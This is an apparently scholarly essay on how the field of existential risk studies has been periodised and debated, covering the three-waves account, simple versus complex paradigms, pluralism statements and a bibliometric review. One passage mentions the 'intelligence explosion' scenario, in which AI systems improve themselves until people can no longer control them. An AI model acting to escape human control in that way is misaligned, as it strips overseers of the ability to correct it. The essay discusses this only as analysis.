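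He described this as work in progress and concluded, against his own side, that one can't assume interacting risks are always worse. The example also shows that an interaction can be worth studying with fairly ordinary tools. It involves two hazards and a physical effect that scientists can model, so it belongs somewhere between the two paradigms. Futerman allows for such cases by borrowing a picture from Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute, in which risks form a network with a densely connected core, where only the complex approach will work, and outer regions where simpler methods work well. He thinks the choice of where to look for the greatest danger probably depends more on starting assumptions than on evidence.

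### Whether complexity earns its cost

Ord welcomed the talk in his comment on *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*. He placed his own work mostly in the simple cluster, agreed that the field should have both approaches, and thought it would be misguided to fight over which was right. But he proposed starting with the simplest model and adding complexity only when a glaring fault requires it. Everyone knows that the world is complicated, he argued, so a complex model has to improve accuracy enough to make up for being harder to use and understand and more likely to fit noise in the data. Simple models can also yield "crisp insights" that other people can check for themselves. In some areas he was happy to wait until supporters of complex models could point to important results.

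Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the Cambridge centre, gave an example. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson had studied how well island nations would cope with various disasters. New Zealand grows plenty of food, but it relies on road transport to distribute it and has closed its only oil refinery. Keeping the refinery open might have made the country more resilient. Belfield doubted that studying hazards one at a time would have revealed this.

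This useful finding came from asking what a country depends on instead of what might strike it. Yet it can be stated as crisply as Ord asks: without fuel, the lorries stop and food doesn't reach people. Accepting it doesn't require believing that the world is irreducibly complex. The finding supports the study of vulnerabilities better than it supports Futerman's broader claim that the simple paradigm's tools are of no use for the complexity that matters most.

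Another commenter, Martijn Klop, suggested testing the broader claim by showing that a model from complexity science, such as a simulation of many interacting agents, explains something that would otherwise go unexplained. He warned that without such results, praise for systems thinking may be unfalsifiable. Futerman had conceded in the talk that the new tools' success was debatable. Belfield also mentioned that the simple paradigm has a practical advantage, since governments, academic fields and campaign groups often organise themselves by hazard too.

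The paradigms don't divide neatly by subject either. Many effective altruists fear an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster until people can no longer control them. Futerman concedes that this fear fits the complex paradigm better than the simple one, since it involves a threshold, a feedback loop and an unknown mechanism of harm. Conversely, he associates Luke Kemp with the complex paradigm, but Kemp has tried to identify the "agents of doom" who produce most of the hazards, which is closer to the simple approach. Futerman suspects that the split comes more from culture than from ideas. His concession about AI helps him in one way, because people who accept a threat from AI without a detailed account of how it would kill everyone can't fairly demand such an account for climate change.

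In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) later drew a similar contrast within the study of AI. Her "decisive" hypothesis is that advanced AI causes an abrupt disaster, and her "accumulative" hypothesis is that many smaller, connected disruptions gradually push society past critical thresholds. Researchers can therefore study the same hazard in either style.

### Creativity and the Statement on Pluralism

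Most of these criticisms are compatible with simply picking the better method for each problem. Futerman argues for more variety than that, drawing on the philosopher Adrian Currie, who compares research to a landscape whose peaks are important findings. Scientists can exploit a peak they have already found or explore in search of others. Exploration should get more weight than usual in the study of existential risk, because nobody can run the decisive experiment and researchers are unsure what questions to ask or even which disciplines matter. Currie wants researchers to be "methodological omnivores", who use whatever method suits the case.

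Futerman worried that the money and culture of effective altruism were working against pluralism. If a few funders decide what to support and are rarely corrected by evidence, their assumptions will shape the whole field, however clever the funders are. He wanted them to pay for work that they considered a dead end, but admitted that he didn't know how to reconcile this with effective altruism's commitment to setting priorities. Currie's argument supports more exploration, but it doesn't establish how much of it to fund, or when to give up on a method that keeps yielding nothing.

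The following year Futerman helped turn the idea into a collective position. The Future of Humanity Institute and the Cambridge centre held a workshop on pluralism from 11 to 14 May 2023, and in August eighteen of the people who attended published the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (Futerman, Beard and colleagues, 2023). Futerman was its principal author. Sandberg signed it, as did Matthijs Maas, one of the authors of *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, and David Thorstad, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. They gave four reasons for pluralism:

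- Uncertainty: the evidence is too thin to make a decisive case for one approach, so the field should hedge its bets.
- Disagreement: people who argue with one another can reach ideas that none of them would have had alone.
- Politics: reducing risk often takes political action, and a varied community can build broader coalitions.
- Ethics: nobody can be certain which moral view is correct, yet moral views affect how people respond to existential risk.

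The first two reasons repeat points from the talk, while the others extend pluralism from methods to politics and values. The signatories accept several definitions of existential risk, including Bostrom's, Cotton-Barratt and Ord's, and one that treats it as inseparable from threats to particular communities or "worlds". They call for more work from neglected disciplines such as anthropology and peace studies, more people from outside the United States and Northern Europe, and less concentrated funding decisions. They don't claim to agree on much else, and one disagreement they list is whether cascades in smaller disasters are a guide to existential ones, a question that Futerman's argument leaves open.

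They also admit that a pluralistic community would have drawbacks. It would take time and money that could go elsewhere. The people and viewpoints that now dominate would have to give up some power, there would be more conflict, and the field would be slower to agree on priorities. That delay would be a serious drawback for effective altruists, since agreeing on priorities is much of the point of effective altruism. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) has published its own statement in support of a pluralistic field.

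Many readers on the Forum were unimpressed. One, quinn, commented that the *Statement on Pluralism* was too vague and asked for "whitelists and blacklists" of what the field should and should not include more of. The signatories had written that differences are a strength, but Halstead pointed out that homophobes and people who want China to invade Taiwan are also scarce in the field, and the signatories presumably didn't want more of them. Halstead argued that everyone already agrees some kinds of diversity are good and others bad, so the statement has no real content without criteria, and suspected that in practice "diversity" would mean more left-wing politics.

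Futerman denied this, pointing to the range of people who had signed and saying he would welcome an approach to existential risk based on Edmund Burke's conservative thought. He accepted that the vagueness was a weakness, but said that a text for so many people to sign had to be vague. He agreed that pluralism must have limits but didn't claim to know where they lie. He hoped a more pluralistic community would work out its own limits better than the signatories could in advance. Besides the wrongness of racists' views, he gave another reason for excluding them, which was that their presence drives away others who would do good work.

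That is a sensible criterion of sorts for behaviour, but it doesn't help with methods. Futerman asked why the field should leave out people who think that God will bring about the apocalypse, and he offered no principle for deciding. When quinn asked for specifics, he listed projects he would like to see, such as mapping the causes of cascades to find the best places to intervene. He also suggested that funders could hold a lottery among all proposals above a certain standard. A lottery would reduce the influence of a few people's tastes, but somebody would still have to set the standard.

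CSER (2024) later published a statement, signed by Ord, Kemp, Beard and Belfield, that comes closer to providing one. The signatories also wanted a wide range of perspectives, but insisted on openness and accountability "in process, evidence, and reasoning". They recalled that eminent academics had once predicted famines that would kill hundreds of millions, while others had warned that humanity was at risk of "degeneration", and that the resulting campaigns did tremendous harm to people deemed unfit to make their own reproductive choices. A rule that researchers must show their evidence and reasoning would exclude some bad work without favouring either paradigm. It would not settle the argument between Futerman and Halstead, since both had shown their evidence and reasoning. The signatories of the 2023 statement had also already listed what should count as evidence among their disagreements.

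## Whether the field's record fits three waves

Cremer and Kemp want a more varied field, but they do not divide its past into three. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they describe a single dominant approach that includes both of Beard and Torres's earlier waves, and they doubt that a coherent alternative exists yet. Other objections to the three-wave account are inferences from the dates and works that Beard and Torres cite. A bibliometric review of the field provides a partial check.

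### One techno-utopian approach

Carla Zoe Cremer was at the Future of Humanity Institute when she wrote the paper, and Luke Kemp was at the Cambridge centre. What they call the "techno-utopian approach" combines total utilitarianism, transhumanism and strong longtermism, which is the view that in some situations we ought to choose whatever we expect to be best for the long-run future. Together these lead to an argument in three steps:

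1. A future with the most advanced technology possible could contain an enormous amount of value, particularly because posthumans would lead more fulfilling lives.
2. Failing to realise that value would be an existential catastrophe.
3. We therefore have an overwhelming duty to avoid such a failure, even if that takes exceptional measures.

Cremer and Kemp regard Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition as a more abstract version of Bostrom's, and Greaves similarly suggests that the two are equivalent. So they have a good case for merging the first two waves on definitions. The case is weaker on values, since an effective altruist can care about the distant future without wanting anyone to become posthuman, and weaker still on methods. Cremer and Kemp describe the combined approach as an "ideal type", a simplified model that individual texts match to varying degrees, and compare it to capitalism,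 which differs from country to country. It can therefore cover both waves without implying that they are identical. Treating them as one approach is enough for criticising the moral assumptions they share, which is Cremer and Kemp's aim, but anyone trying to explain why so much money went to AI safety will need to separate the two waves.

Cremer and Kemp's main criticism is that few people hold these values. In one survey, only 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified as consequentialists, and total utilitarians can be only a fraction of those. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent were men. They also doubt that many people would treat lasting technological stagnation as equivalent to extinction in a nuclear war, as Bostrom's definition does. They accept that an unpopular view may be correct, but think it risky for a field that speaks for humanity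 to rely on one. They would rather separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of extinction, and let the public deliberate about which risks are worth taking.

Cremer and Kemp also question how much the third wave has contributed. Avin and colleagues and Liu and colleagues offered new frameworks, but Cremer and Kemp object that neither group offered a new definition of existential risk, and that few people use the frameworks. In May 2021, Google Scholar showed 1,046 citations for two of Bostrom's papers, from 2002 and 2013, and 24 for Liu and colleagues' *Governing Boring Apocalypses*. Cremer and Kemp call this comparison imperfect, and Bostrom's papers had indeed been out for much longer. The gap is still large after adjusting for age, at about 39 citations per paper per year for Bostrom and 8 for Liu and colleagues. In the 2024 reprint, Cremer and Kemp kept the statement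 that there appears to be no coherent alternative.

Beard and Torres could accept most of this, since they describe the third wave as a "mosaic of opinion" and don't claim that it is the most influential. But it is hard to see how such a mix of opinions can also be a paradigm. If researchers in the third wave disagree about definitions, values, classification and methods, they share only an interest in complex systems and a willingness to disagree. That may be enough for a research style, but the first wave shared more.

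Matt Boyd, who studied how island nations would cope with disasters, raised a different objection to Cremer and Kemp. He praised their paper but was surprised to read that the techno-utopian approach was the field's paradigm. He had worked on existential risk for five or six years without being drawn to transhumanism or strong longtermism. Before that he had worked in healthcare safety, which deals with risks to one patient at a time, and then in public health. He saw extinction as the most extreme case of the same problem.

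Boyd argues that ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis, of the kind health services use, already makes existential risk a priority for the sake of people now alive. Suppose a hypothetical country has 5 million people with an average of 40 years left to live, or 200 million life-years. Cutting the risk that everyone dies by one in 10,000 would save 20,000 life-years in expectation. If the government normally pays $50,000 to save a life-year, it should be willing to pay $1 billion for that reduction.

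Boyd's combination of values and methods doesn't match any of the three waves. He calculates expected benefits, as the effective altruists do, but cares mainly about living people, as Kuhlemann does. He also came to the subject through public health. His comment isn't about the waves, though, and one researcher's experience doesn't refute Cremer and Kemp, who never said that everyone in the field thought alike.

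Beard's 2023 afterword also moved the boundary between the first two waves by placing Bayesian reasoning in the first. This need not contradict the 2020 account, in which Beard and Torres said that expert surveys, toy models and personal estimates had a long history and only became prominent in the second wave. But if a method can move between waves, it doesn't help much in telling them apart. Beard also acknowledges that others, such as Cremer and Kemp, understand the field's history differently.

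### Dates and members

Going by the dates in Beard and Torres's essay, the second and third waves seem to have developed in parallel. Baum founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011, a year before the Cambridge centre opened. His paper with Handoh, an early example of third-wave thinking, came out in 2014. Cotton-Barratt and Ord redefined existential catastrophe in 2015, and Greaves set up the Global Priorities Institute, which works on how to do the most good, in 2018. By then Avin and colleagues were publishing their classification.

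Beard and Torres allow for overlap, so this is consistent with their account if waves are dated by when their ideas became common, but they don't measure when that happened. They also suggest that the third wave arose partly because the field's growth attracted researchers from other disciplines. This explanation fits Avin and colleagues well, since their team at the Cambridge centre included an ecologist, a geneticist and a specialist in disaster law. It fits Baum less well, since he had started his own institute before most of the growth.

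The Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* raises a similar problem. Beard and Torres credit this 1972 report with the first global systems models, which tracked population, consumption, environmental damage and technology together. But they place it in the prehistory, among scientists who they say usually relied on simple causal chains. The best reply is that systems thinking, though already established in environmental science, was new to a field that Bostrom had founded on other ideas. But then the order of the waves reflects when existential risk researchers took up an idea, which may be decades after someone else had it.

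Some of the works that Beard and Torres discuss under the third wave also seem out of place, such as Bostrom's paper on the "vulnerable world". He argues that civilisation is vulnerable because states have a limited ability to police individuals, the world has a limited ability to govern states, and people's motives vary widely. Under those conditions, a new technology could let a small group destroy a city with little effort, or give powerful states a reason to strike first. The word "vulnerable" suggests the third wave, but Bostrom names each vulnerability after an imagined technology, such as "easy nukes". Beard and Torres concede that he keeps the earlier waves' focus on hazards.

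Another is a paper by Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg that sorts defences against extinction into prevention, response and resilience. Cotton-Barratt had helped to write the second wave's definition of existential catastrophe. Martin Rees appears in the prehistory and also helped to write the 2018 classification. The third wave also includes Torres's own work on "agential risk", which is about the sorts of people or groups that would destroy the world if they had the means, such as apocalyptic terrorists and people who think extinction would be morally right. This work adds people to a subject that had concentrated on technology, but it still sorts risks by what sets them off, which the third wave was supposed to have stopped doing.

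Beard and Torres can explain the people, since they say that scholars move between waves. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) supports them, because Sandberg, formerly of the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote it with Beard, Kemp and nine others. The works are harder to explain, because the waves are meant to classify works. Perhaps Beard and Torres included Bostrom's paper for contrast, or perhaps they included it because it appeared at about the same time as the others, which would mean they were using the waves as periods after all.

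Beard and Torres's own position may have affected these choices. Both belong to the third wave, they present Torres as the first scholar to propose the study of agential risk, and Beard works at the Cambridge centre that produced the wave's best-known classification. But insiders know the literature well, and Beard and Torres also give the earlier waves credit. The centre as a whole may not share their outlook. In the discussion of the 2023 statement on pluralism, one commenter wrote that much of the centre was indifferent to the unorthodox views for which outsiders know it, or disagreed with them to various degrees. On this view, a few active groups give a misleading impression of the rest.

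### Ten clusters of research

In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) studied the field without assuming any waves. On 3 July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and found 3,437 documents that mention "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk". They counted two documents as similar if they shared many references, giving less weight to references that many other documents also cited, so that two papers wouldn't look alike merely because both cited Bostrom.

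A program then grouped the documents into clusters. The researchers read titles and abstracts, and discarded clusters that had nothing to do with global catastrophe, such as those in which "existential risk" referred to a patient's illness. This left ten clusters, with 1,105 documents according to a manuscript version by Jehn and colleagues. They named the clusters:

- Foundations
- Artificial intelligence
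- Climate change
- Governance
- Pandemics
- Transhumanism
- Global resilience and food security
- Risk management and mitigation
- Reasoning and risk
- Emerging biotechnologies, emerging futures

Most of these clusters are subjects, and only one resembles a wave. Jehn and colleagues partly attribute the transhumanism cluster to many early researchers' links with that movement, which fits Beard and Torres's account of the first wave. Effective altruism has no cluster of its own. Papers on longtermism fall under "Foundations", together with Bostrom's 2002 paper, which is the founding document of the first wave, and two leading works of the third, Baum and Handoh's framework and Avin and colleagues' classification. Works from the first and third waves therefore draw on similar enough literature to be grouped together.

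This is some evidence against treating the waves as separate research traditions, but it isn't conclusive. People who propose an alternative to Bostrom's ideas have to cite them, so their references will resemble those of his supporters. Clustering by references also tends to group papers by subject. A climate scientist who studies cascades and one who studies direct heat deaths will cite many of the same papers, even if Beard and Torres would put them in different waves.

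The timing fits the account better. Jehn and colleagues found that output rose from around 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Documents on foundations and governance made up a larger share of the field before 2010, and research then spread more evenly across the clusters. The cluster on resilience and food security, which most resembles the third wave, began in 2015, a year after Baum and Handoh's paper. This looks like the growth and diversification that Beard and Torres describe. But Jehn and colleagues note that other new fields, such as "degrowth" research, diversify in the same way. A field can spread into new subjects just by growing, without a change of paradigm.

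Events also affect what the field publishes. In 2020 the total number of documents fell, although the number on pandemics rose. Jehn and colleagues think Covid-19 may have drawn researchers away from other subjects. Beard and Torres explain the field's development mainly through its values and methods, so they would have trouble explaining a change like this.

Jehn and colleagues' own summary of the field's history has two stages. Early researchers assessed large hazards one at a time, and later ones criticised this as too simple and divided risk into hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. This is closer to Futerman's two paradigms than to three waves. Jehn and colleagues name Ord's *The Precipice* as one of the clearest descriptions of the early approach. That approach was evidently still in active use in 2020, when the book came out, two years after the classifications by Avin and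 colleagues and Liu and colleagues.

The review isn't wholly independent of the debate. Kemp co-wrote it, two other co-authors work at the Cambridge centre, and Jehn signed the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*. This is less of a concern for the search and the clustering, because Jehn and colleagues published their code and data. They recommend that researchers make more connections between clusters and with the study of systemic risk, which suggests that the third wave's methods were not yet standard.

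### What would count against the account

Beard and Torres's disclaimers protect their account from many of these objections. If the waves are not groups, do not replace one another and allow people to move freely between them, then an early third-wave paper or an author who appears in two waves is weak evidence against the account. But if no evidence could count against it, the account would classify the literature without explaining much about it.

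Two people could test the three-waves account by using the four criteria to assign each of a hundred papers to a wave, without seeing authors' names or dates. If they often disagreed, the categories would be too vague to use. If they agreed on each criterion but could not predict a paper's values or methods from its definition of existential risk, the waves would not be paradigms, because a paradigm's definitions, values and methods belong together. Boyd's mixture of cost-effectiveness and concern for the living would then be typical of the field. If the share of papers on vulnerability and exposure had not grown since 2014, there would be little reason to call that approach a wave.

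Jehn and colleagues' data could supply the papers for such a test. The test would still be needed because their clusters are based on shared references, which don't show an author's moral views. For the same reason, confirming Beard and Torres's estimate of how many of the field's scholars were longtermist effective altruists in 2020 would take a survey.

### Longer histories

Beard's other example of a different history is *X-Risk* (2020) by Thomas Moynihan. Jehn and colleagues say Moynihan's work traces the ideas behind existential risk from the eighteenth century to the present. Such a history is mainly about how people came to believe that humanity could die out.

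Beard and Torres agree that this belief is recent and give four reasons. Most scientists denied that any species could go extinct until Georges Cuvier showed that bones found in Siberia and North America came from mammoths and mastodons. Many people thought humans stood apart from nature, at least until Darwin. Religion dominated ideas about humanity's fate. And until the second half of the twentieth century, the only thing scientists agreed could kill everyone was the eventual running down of the universe.

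Beard and Torres's own account of the field's prehistory shows how much depended on discoveries outside the field. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs, at a time when many scientists thought that mass extinctions were an illusion caused by gaps in the fossil record. The identification of the Chicxulub crater in Mexico in 1990 persuaded most of them that global catastrophes had happened. Beard and Torres think that the Alvarezes' proposal helped to spur research on nuclear winter, and neither transhumanism nor effective altruism had any part in this work.

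A history of the danger itself would have still other turning points. The Doomsday Clock stood at two minutes to midnight in 1953, after the United States and the Soviet Union had tested hydrogen bombs, and at seventeen minutes in 1991, after the Cold War. Both dates fall before Beard and Torres's first wave. Beard and Bronson's chapter covers this period, so Beard has written histories of both the danger and the field. Starting in 2002 can make older ideas, such as those in *The Limits to Growth*, look new when the field adopts them.

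### Since 2020

Other researchers have cited Beard and Torres's essay mostly as a source on the field's origins. Cremer and Kemp cite it for the claim that the field began with Bostrom, and Jehn and colleagues cite it when discussing which works feature in histories of the field. The phrase "third wave" also appears in a 2023 scheme for the history of effective altruism and in another for AI safety, but those schemes cover different movements from the one Beard and Torres describe.

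Beard and Torres expected more public attention, a longer list of threats and greater diversity to shape the field after 2020. Judging by the number of publications, they were right that the subject would become less neglected. The field's topics have also become somewhat more varied, but its authors have diversified much less, and not as widely as supporters of pluralism hoped. Jehn and colleagues found that authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contribute about 60 per cent of publications, and that around 75 per cent of authors are men.

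The Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom, Ord and Sandberg worked, has since closed. Its closure does not by itself mark the end of the first two waves, because Beard and Torres never tied a wave to one institution and the ideas have persisted without the institute. AI, which many longtermists prioritize, has more papers than any other subject in Jehn and colleagues' review, with climate change close behind. Some of the AI papers concern superintelligence, while others deal with cyberattacks, political tension or the use of AI in government. The AI papers therefore include work in the style of the earlier waves and work closer to the third.

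The review probably understates how much AI safety has grown. Jehn and colleagues warn that the research relevant to global catastrophe extends far beyond the documents that use their two search terms, and an engineer can work on making AI systems safe without mentioning extinction. As more of this work happens outside existential risk studies, a history of the field will cover a smaller share of the work on the risk that many of its members fear most.
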